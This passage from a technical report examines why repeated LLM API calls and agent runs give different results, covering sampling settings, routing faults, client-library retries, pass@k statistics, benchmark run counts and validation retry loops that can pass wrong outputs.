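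A small change in the model's probabilities leaves most seeded choices the same, so a reply in the same forum thread went too far in calling the seed a false promise that is pointless if the probabilities change from run to run. The fingerprint is harder to defend. In *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*, another user reported varying outputs and an empty fingerprint field, so there was no way to tell whether the servers had changed between calls.

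### The end of temperature zero

Anthropic's 2025 API reference listed a temperature setting from 0 to 1, with 1 as the default. Anthropic warned that results would not be fully deterministic even at 0. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude 4.7 and later models return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. The API version dated 21 October 2026 removes these settings for every model. Anthropic advises leaving them out and steering the model through the prompt.

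This change can affect customers who haven't changed their requests. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list new releases of its client libraries (the code that programs use to call the API) that default to the October version. A program that sends temperature zero to Claude Opus 4.6 can therefore start failing after a routine library upgrade. Retrying won't help, because the server will reject the same request every time, which makes this a Bohrbug in Gray's terms.

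GPT-6 Astra does not support custom temperature or top-p values either, and it no longer returns token probabilities, so customers can't check whether two replies diverged where the leading tokens were almost equally likely. Google's handling of sampling settings varies by model. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still sends a temperature of zero and a seed of 5 to Gemini 3.5 Flash. But Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the temperature and both cutoff settings, according to a post by the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, who cites Google's migration guide.

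| Model and route | Result of asking for temperature zero |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic, older API version | Accepted, without a guarantee of identical replies |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later, from Anthropic | Error |
| Any Claude model, from Anthropic, October 2026 API version | Error |
| Claude Opus 4.7, through OpenRouter | Ignored |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not supported |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored |

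An error is better for the programmer, who then knows the setting was not applied. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, silently drops the temperature for Claude Opus 4.7, so the request succeeds and the setting has no effect. Each retry is then a new sample at whatever randomness the provider has chosen, although someone who sees a temperature of zero in the code might reasonably expect nearly the same text.

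### How often repeated calls disagree

Atil and colleagues (2024) published an early systematic measurement in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran five models ten times on each of eight common tasks, with settings that should have made the output deterministic. Accuracy on the same task varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model gave repeatable accuracy on every task.

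They also calculated the best and worst scores that the ten runs allowed. The best score counts a question as correct if any run got it right, and the worst counts it only if all ten did. The gap between them reached 70%.

Suppose a model takes a 100-question test ten times. It gets 40 questions right every time, 10 wrong every time, and the other 50 right in some runs and wrong in others. Taking the best answer to each question from the ten runs would give a score of 90, and taking the worst would give 40. Any single run might still score about 65, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The average can therefore look stable even when half of the answers might change on a retry. For a program that retries one call, the gap between 40 and 90 matters more than the average.

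Atil and colleagues also measured agreement in the full text separately from agreement in the final answer, because two replies can word their reasoning differently and still pick the same option. A program that reads only the chosen option will encounter far fewer differences than one that passes the whole text to another model.

These figures describe models from 2024, and nobody can repeat the experiment unchanged on GPT-6 Astra or a current Claude model. Without a temperature of zero, a test of repeated calls measures the intended randomness together with the effects of rounding and batching, and an outside customer can't separate the two.

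### When the retry reaches a different system

A provider may run one model on many servers that are not all identical. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) reports that, from 5 August 2025, the company's routing software sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, where the answers were worse. A load balancing change on 29 August increased the misrouting, which affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

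The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one request reached a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go to the same one. If the router had chosen a server independently each time, a user who got a bad answer in the worst hour would have had an 84% chance of reaching a healthy server on the next try. Sticky routing lowered that chance, but Anthropic did not publish by how much. The postmortem describes follow-up messages, not automatic retries, but a retry from the same session would probably take the same route.

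Replies to repeated requests are not always independent. A program that sends a request three times and takes the majority answer relies on the errors being unrelated, but one faulty server can produce the same mistake in all three replies.

The two other faults in the postmortem were more intermittent. A misconfiguration on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies. A compiler bug sometimes made the software miss the most probable token. Anthropic noted that the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A retry could get around such a fault, as it does with Gray's Heisenbugs, but it would also make the fault harder to notice.

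The differences can be larger between companies that host the same open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Simon Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported a test in which Artificial Analysis ran a mathematics exam 32 times on each of several hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The best hosts scored 93.3%, Azure scored 80% and the lowest scored 36.7%. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning effort setting. Requests set to high effort ran at medium and returned no error. A router that sends a retry to another host can therefore change the quality of the answer as well as its wording.

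A provider can change a model without changing its name. The name chat-latest in OpenAI's API refers to the model currently used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI replaced that model on 7 October and again on 24 November 2026. A retry across either date could go to a different model. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and three days later fixed a bug that had made them worse at understanding images. It recommended that customers retry the affected work, which was sound advice because the retry would not draw from the same distribution as the first attempt. The fingerprint would have been the obvious way to notice such a change.

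OpenAI's customers can also choose a service tier, which sets the price and speed of processing, but OpenAI notes that it may use a different tier from the one requested. It is not publicly known whether two tiers produce numerically different results. The response includes the tier used, so a client can log it.

A provider can also switch models deliberately. Claude Fable 5.2 has safety classifiers that decline some requests, and customers can ask the server to retry those on a substitute model, according to Anthropic's *Create a Message*. The permitted substitutes are Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. The client sends one request and gets one reply, which may come from a substitute.

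In a long conversation, the substitute model also works without the earlier reasoning, even though the client sends the same history. Claude returns its reasoning in encoded blocks, which the client sends back with the next message, and no model outside the 5.2 pair can read the blocks that Fable 5.2 writes. If a retry or a router moves the conversation to a model outside that pair, the API drops the blocks and the request still succeeds, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. An optional header makes the API list the dropped blocks, and a program that allows such switches should log that list.

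### Recovering a lost answer

If the network loses a finished answer, the client would ideally fetch that answer instead of having the model generate a new one. This works only if the provider stored the answer and the client knows its identifier. An ordinary call returns the identifier with the reply, so a client that received nothing can't fetch the answer.

OpenAI's Responses API largely solves this with a background mode. The server immediately returns an identifier, which the client uses to check for the result while the server keeps working. If the connection drops while the client is waiting, the client only has to send another status request. In November 2026 OpenAI added slower background processing, with a two-hour window at 30% below the standard price or an eight-hour window at 40% below. Since October, its Agents API, which runs whole agents on OpenAI's side, has also let clients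 retrieve the messages and tool calls of a single turn. However, if the network loses the first response, which contains the identifier, a simple retry starts a second job.

Anthropic presents its nearest equivalent for ordinary calls as a way to send smaller requests. Since November 2026, a client has been able to ask the server to keep a conversation, then continue it by naming the previous response and sending only the new messages. The conversation expires five minutes after its last request. This feature doesn't help a client that never received the identifier of the lost reply. Anthropic's batch service does, because the client labels each request itself and can collect the results later, but it suits large offline jobs better than a conversation with a waiting user.

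If a stream breaks partway, with some models the client can send the partial reply back as the start of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. The continued reply has the same distribution as an uninterrupted one, because the probability of a whole reply is the probability of its first part times the probability of the rest given that first part. This holds as long as the model and settings are the same and the break doesn't fall in the middle of a token. A customer who has already read "Monday" won't see it change to "Friday" when the connection returns. Continuing also avoids the bias against long replies that comes from discarding partial replies and redrawing.

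Newer Claude models have mostly dropped this option too. Anthropic calls it prefill, and using it on Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error. Anthropic makes an exception after a refusal, which can come with a token that lets an eligible substitute model continue the partial text once, within five minutes, so the finished reply would contain text from two models.

### Retries inside the client library

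Many programs retry model calls without any retry code of their own. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's official Python libraries retried a failed call up to twice by default after connection errors, timeouts, rate limits and server errors. The default timeout was ten minutes. One line of code could make three attempts, and the program received the first successful reply with no sign of whether it came from a retry. Anthropic's Python library moved to version 2.0.0 in October 2026 with breaking changes, so these defaults may have changed.

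If the program also has its own loop of three attempts, a single step can send nine requests. Amazon's guide warns about this multiplication, and with a language model, each request that reaches the model may also produce a different answer.

Some errors on the library's list are riskier to retry than others. Since September 2026 OpenAI has returned one code when a customer's traffic rises too fast and another when the model is overloaded. Either response may include a minimum waiting time, and if it doesn't, OpenAI advises exponential backoff. Both errors probably come before the model has written anything, whereas a timeout may discard a complete reply that the provider has charged for. The 2025 libraries retried after either kind of error. A programmer who needs to distinguish them can set the library's retry count to zero and write a loop that records each attempt, its error, and the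 model and service tier that answered.

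## One coding agent run ten times on the same tasks

An agent calls its model many times in one run, and each call reads what the earlier calls and tools produced. Redrawing one reply partway through a run therefore changes the input to every later call. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how far such changes spread by running coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks.

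The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a public test in which an agent tries to resolve real issues from software projects. Unit tests determine whether it succeeded. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the program that passes the task to the model, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The study used three models: Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding; and Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter coding model from Mistral. It paired each model with two scaffolds: nano-agent, a minimal one the team wrote, and R2E-Gym, a fuller one used to train DeepSWE-preview. Each of the six agents ran at a recommended temperature and again at temperature zero, for twelve setups in total. Running each setup ten times on 500 tasks produced 60,000 trajectories.

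The table gives the average share of tasks solved, with the standard deviation across the ten runs.

| Agent | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
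| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. A single run of Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature could have scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4%.

At temperature zero, the standard deviation was unchanged for two agents and higher for four. Ten runs give a standard deviation only to within about a quarter either way, so the increases may be due to chance, but nothing suggests a decrease. DeepSWE-preview also scored between 11 and 15 points lower at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that this model solves more problems when it can explore, which is consistent with the small agents described earlier that kept repeating a failed tool call under deterministic decoding.

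### Where two runs part

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of trajectories token by token, starting after the shared prompt. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median pair first differed at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 9 and 32. At both temperatures, the runs diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. Temperature zero kept the runs identical for only a few dozen more tokens, and after that the model was continuing from different text in each run. That is probably why the scores vary just as much at temperature zero.

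Long runs would diverge even if the model were far more repeatable than this. Suppose each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing between two runs. By the formula given earlier, a single call that writes 1,000 tokens diverges about 10% of the time, and most people who tested it would call it stable. An agent that writes 50,000 tokens over a run, perhaps in twenty calls of 2,500 tokens each, diverges more than 99% of the time, even though each of those calls has a 78% chance of repeating exactly.

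The measured rate of divergence is much higher than 1 in 10,000, at least near the start. A median of 56 tokens implies a rate of roughly 1.2% per token, whereas Horace He's 1,000 replies about Richard Feynman all agreed for 102 tokens. A plausible reason is that a biography opens with facts that have one natural wording, while a model can begin reasoning about a bug with any of several equally good phrases. Tools can also add differences, for example through timing, but they can't explain a split before the first tool call.

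Most of these splits change only the wording. In one that did more, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were asked to make the Paginator class iterable in Django, a Python web framework. Both wrote the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one run proposed searching for the class and the other proposed checking the Django source code. The first then searched a single file at an assumed path, while the second searched the whole directory. The first run failed because it put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. The second put it in the right place and passed.

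Bjarnason and colleagues present this as one token cascading into opposite outcomes, but the two runs aren't quite enough to establish that. The first run had found the right file. It made its mistake later, when it inserted the method, and another sample might have gone right at that point. To show that token 94 mattered, researchers would need to sample many continuations from each side of the split and compare their success rates.

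Runs that differ in thousands of tokens can still follow the same few plans. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times at temperature 0.7 on each of 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents. The agent could search, retrieve a document or finish. The ten runs for each question produced 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences on average, depending on the model. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), describes a similar pattern, in which repeated runs tend to use the same kinds of action but in a different order.

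When the actions differ, they tend to differ early. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that 60% of first divergences between repeated tool-calling runs fell within the first two steps, and suggests comparing the first one or two tool calls with a reference run as a low-overhead monitor. In Mehta's data, Llama 3.1 70B diverged at step 2 on about half of the questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did so on 4% to 6%.

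These results don't show that a plan settles after the first few steps, or that resampling a later step is unlikely to change it. Two runs can diverge for the first time only once, so first divergences are concentrated in the early steps even if every step is equally unstable. A constant 37% chance of diverging at each step would also put 60% of first divergences in the first two steps.

### A call redrawn at step 12 of 20

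In a made-up example, an agent works on an online shop whose function `price(item)` returns a price in dollars. The cart, the invoice, the confirmation email and the sales report all use this function. The agent's task is to add support for euros.

The agent spends nine steps reading code and running tests, then decides to make currency a required argument. At step 10 it changes the function to `price(item, currency)`, and at step 11 it updates the cart to match. At step 12 the model writes the same change for the invoice, but the call times out and the client library sends the request again.

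The new reply instead adds a separate function, `price_in_euros(item)`, and uses it in the invoice. At the next step, the agent uses it in the email too. The agent leaves the sales report alone because the report needs only dollars. That would be right if the old function still worked as before, but since step 10 it has required a currency, and the report calls it without one. The agent tests the invoice and the email, both pass, and it finishes at step 20 with a sales report that crashes.

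Either plan would have worked if the agent had followed it from start to finish. The run fails because the agent carries out half of one plan and half of the other on the same files. Nothing in the log looks wrong, because the lost reply never reached the agent. Someone reading the trajectory sees the agent switch plans at step 12 for no apparent reason.

The model could catch this, because the conversation still contains its edits from steps 10 and 11, and a careful model would notice that the function had changed. Both scaffolds in the 60,000-trajectory study keep the whole conversation. Many production agents shorten it by summarising older messages, which Bjarnason and colleagues left for future work. A summary that reads "updated the pricing code" would hide the conflict.

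Restarting the run on a clean copy of the files avoids the mixture but repeats eleven steps. It also makes the second attempt independent of the first, which matters when estimating how much a second attempt helps.

### What a second attempt is worth

Two measures describe repeated attempts. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is pass^k. With k = 1 they are the same number, the ordinary success rate. If a task succeeded c times in m recorded runs, the study estimates them by counting every way of choosing k of those runs:

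pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. Suppose an agent solved a task in 4 of 10 runs. Of the 252 ways to choose five runs, 6 contain no success, so pass@5 is 98%. None of the 252 contains five successes, so pass^5 is zero.

For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, pass@1 is 34.4%. Bjarnason and colleagues found that at least one of five attempts succeeded 52.9% of the time (pass@5) and all five succeeded 15.5% of the time (pass^5). If every attempt were an independent draw with a 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% (1 − 0.656⁵) and pass^5 would be 0.5% (0.344⁵). Retrying helped much less than independence would predict, and the agent was much more consistent.

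The error comes from applying the average success rate to every task. Attempts at one task can be independent even if tasks differ in difficulty. If the agent always solved the same 34.4% of tasks and never solved the others, pass@5 and pass^5 would both be 34.4%. The measured values lie between that figure and the values expected if all tasks were equally difficult.

A common way to describe unequal difficulty is to assume tasks' success rates follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives the formula for pass@k under this assumption. Bjarnason and colleagues didn't fit such a curve, but α = 0.21 and β = 0.40 reproduce their pass@1 and pass@5. With those values, the agent would have less than a 5% chance of success on about 39% of tasks and more than a 95% chance on about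 12%.

The chance that the next attempt succeeds after n failures is then α / (α + β + n), or 0.21 / (0.61 + n), which is 13% after one failure.

| Attempt | Chance of success after earlier failures | Solved so far | Solved so far if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | 13% | 43% | 57% |
| 3 | 8% | 48% | 72% |
| 4 | 6% | 51% | 81% |
| 5 | 5% | 53% | 88% |

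Retries succeed less often because the tasks that fail tend to be the harder ones, not because the model gets worse at a given task between attempts. The first round takes about three runs for each task it solves, the second about eight and the third about twelve. These figures assume the program can tell which runs failed. Unit tests make that fairly easy here, but many automatic checks are less reliable.

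The two-parameter curve fits imperfectly, predicting a pass^5 of 17.8%, a little above the measured 15.5%. Fitting pass@1 and pass^5 instead gives α of about 0.27 and β of about 0.51, and a 15% chance that a second attempt passes after the first fails. The spread between whole runs offers a rough check. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of passing, the standard deviation of the score between runs would be 2.1 points. The first curve predicts a lower value, 1.3, because tasks that always pass or always fail add no variation. The measured value was 1.5. The estimate of 13% to 15% looks about right for this agent, but it shouldn't be carried over to others. Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym at temperature zero rose from 35% on one attempt to 60% on five, a much larger gain from retrying.

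Each attempt after the fifth solves fewer new tasks than the one before. For large k, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). With α at 0.21, halving that share takes about 27 times as many attempts, so going from 47% unsolved after 5 attempts to 24% would take about 136 attempts in total. Extrapolating that far from ten runs is risky because the result depends almost entirely on how many tasks have a tiny but nonzero chance of being solved on each attempt. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends fitting the curve to the number of successes on each task instead of to the average pass@k, and doing extra runs on the hardest tasks.

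Their method assumes that each attempt is independent, with a fixed chance of success. They explicitly exclude attempts that learn from earlier ones, such as repairing code after reading an error message. The same assumption rules out retries that start from half-edited files and runs that share a database with the previous run.

Mehta's results show the same limit without a fitted curve. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points over a single run. He explains that an early wrong action commits an agent to a wrong path. That can explain why one run fails, but runs don't affect each other, so when several make the same mistake, the cause has to be something they share, such as the question or the model's habits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 61% of its errors on questions where it behaved consistently, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B, which gained the most from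 majority voting.

### Whether newer models behave differently

The three models in the 60,000-trajectory study have open weights, and none was at the frontier by late 2026. Newer studies suggest that better models haven't eliminated the problem.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task. The tasks were 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. If an agent solves a task in a fraction p of its runs, its consistency score on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency stayed low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they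 have more ways to solve a task.

Some of the models ran at temperature zero so that any variation would come from sources other than sampling. The reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.7, ran at the provider's default, so their variation includes ordinary sampling. The consistency score is also somewhat too high, since an agent that succeeds half the time would average 0.2 over five runs even though its true consistency is zero.

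*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) is a smaller test that gave four models from autumn 2026 eight attempts at each of 50 simulated banking tasks. In 25 of the tasks, the agent works with a simulated bank employee who answers questions, approves payments and changes instructions. The table covers only these tasks.

| Model | Attempts that fully passed | Tasks never passed | Tasks sometimes passed | Tasks passed all eight times |
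|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 7 | 16 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 3 | 22 | 0 |

Of the two extremes, GPT-6.1 Sol has the higher average, but Grok 4.7 passed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once and Sol only 14. A developer who can rerun a task safely and recognise a good result would get more out of Grok. Sol is the better choice for a job that runs once with nobody watching, because it passed five tasks dependably and Grok passed none dependably.

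The other 25 tasks, which have no simulated employee, were not equally difficult either. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 42% of its attempts at them. If it had that chance on every attempt at every task, it would pass all eight attempts at a task about 0.1% of the time. It passed all eight on 6 of the 25 tasks.

Some failures barely depended on chance. In one task, the agents had to credit a customer for returned payments after fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, across all four models, they deducted the fees from the credit and then charged them again. A retry would usually repeat this error, as with one of Gray's Bohrbugs. Rupawalla's tasks come from one company, and models did part of the grading, although two different models agreed on about 98% of full passes. Another model plays the bank employee, so a rerun generates new replies from the employee as well as the agent.

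Results tend to vary most on tasks of medium difficulty. When *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding agent five times on 32 scenarios, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 varied. The overall quality score nevertheless had a standard deviation of less than 1 point on a scale of 100. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found over 23,392 runs of ten models that the average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. But longer tasks did not make every model's results more variable. The six weaker models varied about as much on long tasks as on short ones, because they failed nearly all of the time.

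### How many runs a comparison needs

Rerunning the same agent can move its score by a few points, so a comparison between two agents needs to allow for that variation. In the 60,000-trajectory study, the median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. With that much variation, two runs of the same agent will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. Many papers report improvements of that size from one run of each agent.

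Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs per agent from a standard formula. To detect a true gap of Δ when the standard deviation between runs is σ,

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)².

The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many runs.

| True gap between agents | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
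|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs each | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

They advise estimating pass@1 from several runs, choosing the number of runs by this calculation, and reporting pass@k and pass^k alongside pass@1. Comparing two agents with 36 runs each on 500 tasks takes 36,000 trajectories. The models they ran locally produced 40,000 trajectories, using about 3,500 hours on data-centre GPUs.

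The values of σ describe one benchmark with particular models and conditions, so they shouldn't be copied to other tests, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out. On a single task, the noise can be much larger relative to the differences people care about. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each result by how well it ranked late flights above punctual ones. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The standard deviation within a typical pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared two pairings that used the same model by the average of three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling these agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

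Single runs did not reliably show which model was better. Over 52 runs per pairing, agents using GLM-5.3 clearly did better on average than agents using the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash. But in comparisons of one run each, the smaller model won 28% of the time. Mehta estimates that single-run evaluations rank models in the wrong order 29.3% of the time.

Choosing one good result takes far fewer runs than ranking agents does. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka discarded runs that broke the task's data rules, then kept the best of several attempts by its score on a separate set of flights. The best of three raised the median result by 0.0081 over a single attempt, and the best of ten raised it by 0.0136, so the last seven attempts added less than the second and third. Most of the benefit came from avoiding an unusually poor run. The gains shrank to about a quarter of that size on flights from the following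 year, so they were partly specific to the year of data that the agents tuned on.

More runs reduce the uncertainty from variation between runs, which is all the formula covers, but a different list of tasks might still favour the other agent. In Rupawalla's test, Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each of the 25 tasks without a simulated employee eight times, and its success rate on them could still be placed only between 26.5% and 58.0% because there were so few tasks. *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of agents that build web applications, repeated its tests of closed models three times and warns that gaps of about 0.01 in its scores do not establish a ranking, partly because the repeats don't show how much the scores depend on the choice of its 32 applications.

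A rerun that scores 2 points below a published figure has not failed to replicate it, even with the same model, scaffold and temperature. Without the number of runs and the spread between them, a reader can't tell whether a 4-point gap comes from a fault in the setup or from normal variation between runs.

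## A loop that retries until the output passes a check

Benchmarks count every run of an agent, including the bad ones, but a program that uses a model in production usually tests each output automatically and asks the model again if the test fails. The rest of the system then receives only outputs that passed.

### How validation libraries retry

Instructor and Pydantic AI, two Python libraries for getting structured data out of language models, both have this loop built in. The programmer describes the output as a schema, such as an object with a customer name, a quantity and a delivery date, and the library checks each reply against it. According to Instructor's *Retry Mechanisms*, the library adds any validation errors to the prompt as feedback and asks again. Pydantic's *Retries* describes a similar loop, in which the model receives the error details followed by "Fix the errors and try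 again." Pydantic AI allows one such retry by default and raises an error once the limit is reached. The check can be any function the programmer writes, so it can test facts and business rules as well as format.

A retry limit does not always cap the total number of failures in a run. Pydantic AI counts failed calls separately for each tool and resets the count when the tool succeeds, so a tool that alternates between failure and success can fail many times in one run despite a limit of one retry.

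The simplest loop resends the original prompt without the failed output. If it allows five tries, it returns the same output as a program that draws five outputs at once, scores each 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and keeps the first one with the highest score. The only difference is that the loop stops drawing once an output passes. The loop is therefore best-of-k with a yes-or-no score, although most programmers would call it error handling. If the loop also adds the error to the prompt, later outputs come from a different prompt, but the loop still selects among them.

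### Which outputs get through

Let p be the chance that a try produces a correct output, a the chance that the check passes a correct output, and b the chance that it passes an incorrect one. With probability pa, a try produces a correct output that passes, and with probability (1 − p)b, it produces an incorrect output that passes. Otherwise, the check rejects the output. The chance that a try passes is s = pa + (1 − p)b.

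The program reaches the third try only if the check rejected the first two outputs, which has probability (1 − s)². That factor applies equally to right and wrong outputs, so the ratio of right to wrong among the passes is the same on every try. The share of accepted outputs that are right is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The number of tries doesn't appear in the formula. More tries raise the chance that some output passes, but they don't make a passing output more likely to be right. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves the same result for agents that work through a chain of steps, and adds that a loop without a limit needs 1/s model calls per step on average.

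Suppose the check passes every right output (a = 1) and one wrong output in five (b = 0.2). The table compares a task where the model is right 60% of the time with one where it is right 5% of the time. A silent error is a wrong output that passes the check, and a visible failure is a loop in which no try passes.

| Tries allowed | Right (p = 0.6) | Silent error (p = 0.6) | Visible failure (p = 0.6) | Right (p = 0.05) | Silent error (p = 0.05) | Visible failure (p = 0.05) |
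|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 8% | 32% | 5% | 19% | 76% |
| 2 | 79% | 11% | 10% | 9% | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 85% | 11% | 3% | 12% | 44% | 44% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% | 0.3% | 16% | 59% | 25% |

Retrying works well on the easier task. It eliminates nearly all the visible failures, turning 7.5 of them into right answers for each one it turns into a silent error. On the harder task, the loop produces almost four silent errors for each extra right answer. The pass rate rises from 24% to 75%, but 79% of the accepted outputs are wrong whether the loop allows one try or five. Someone who monitors only the pass rate might wrongly conclude that the retries had tripled the system's reliability.

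A small share of silent errors also adds up when an agent uses such a loop at every step. At p = 0.6, about 12% of accepted outputs are wrong, so an agent that needs ten correct outputs in a row has a 71% chance of accepting at least one wrong one.

### How good real checks are

A value of 0.2 for b isn't especially pessimistic. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, Rykhtik (2026) gave two small models, Ornith 1.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B, 72 programming tasks in Python, SQL and shell. The check ran only the examples visible in the task, and Rykhtik later used separate hidden tests to determine whether the accepted program was right. In 16 of the 40 Python tasks, the prompt had no runnable example, so the check could only confirm that the code was valid and defined the requested function.

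The check rejected no right answers, so a was 1. It passed 17 of Ornith's 35 wrong first answers and 9 of Gemma's 32, so b was about 0.49 for Ornith and 0.28 for Gemma. The loop stops at the first pass, so it never retried those wrong answers. Rykhtik calculates that even a perfect retry after every rejection would have left Ornith at 76.4% and Gemma at 87.5%.

Better tests help much more than additional tries. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measured how many wrong programs passed all the tests on a random sample of 300 programming problems. Adding generated tests cut the average from 8.27% to 2.11%. If b takes those values and the model is right 5% of the time, the share of accepted programs that are right rises from 39% to 71%. The stricter tests also rejected some programs known to be correct, on 134 of 257 problems. That does much less harm, because the loop can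 try again after rejecting a right answer. If a fell from 1 to 0.9, the 71% would drop only to 69%.

Some checks are themselves random. A flaky test might pass a broken program one time in five because of timing. If the pipeline runs the test up to three times and accepts the program on any pass, b rises from 0.2 to 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes this as best-of-n selection against the pipeline's own infrastructure noise. It allows a rerun when the record shows that the program and the test were identical and only the environment differed, and it recommends recording how many attempts a pass took.

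### Why the fifth try deserves less trust than the first

The formula describes a single task with a fixed p. Across many tasks, outputs accepted on later tries are less likely to be right, because easy tasks tend to pass early and more of those still being retried are hard. Suppose half of a program's tasks have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.05, with the same check as before. Then 71% of the outputs accepted on the first try are right, compared with 26% of those accepted on the fifth.

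Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts a model needed before its answers included both a pass and a failure, then had human experts re-examine answers that an automatic verifier had passed. The experts rejected 28% of them when two attempts were enough, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. The study concerns training data, where a lucky guess with broken reasoning counts as a bad example, so the rates may be lower for a program that needs only the final answer. Two language models that judged the same answers found at most about half as many errors as the experts. Using a model as the check can therefore leave b high without anyone noticing.

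In Rykhtik's data, only Ornith was wrong more often on retries that passed the check than on first answers that passed. It was wrong on 31% of those first answers and on 8 of the 15 retries. Gemma was wrong on 18% of the first answers and on 2 of the 13 retries. The retries include both redraws and repairs, and there are too few to conclude more.

A late pass is therefore weaker evidence than an early one, and a program that records only the final output doesn't preserve which attempt passed. The effect also limits how many retries are worthwhile. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew 200 programs per task from each of several models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. They used its original tests as the check and a much larger test suite to judge whether programs were correct. A correct program earned 1 point, an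 accepted wrong one lost between 0 and 8, and no answer scored zero. Even with no penalty for extra draws, the best number of tries was often below ten, and it was zero for weak models when wrong programs carried large penalties.

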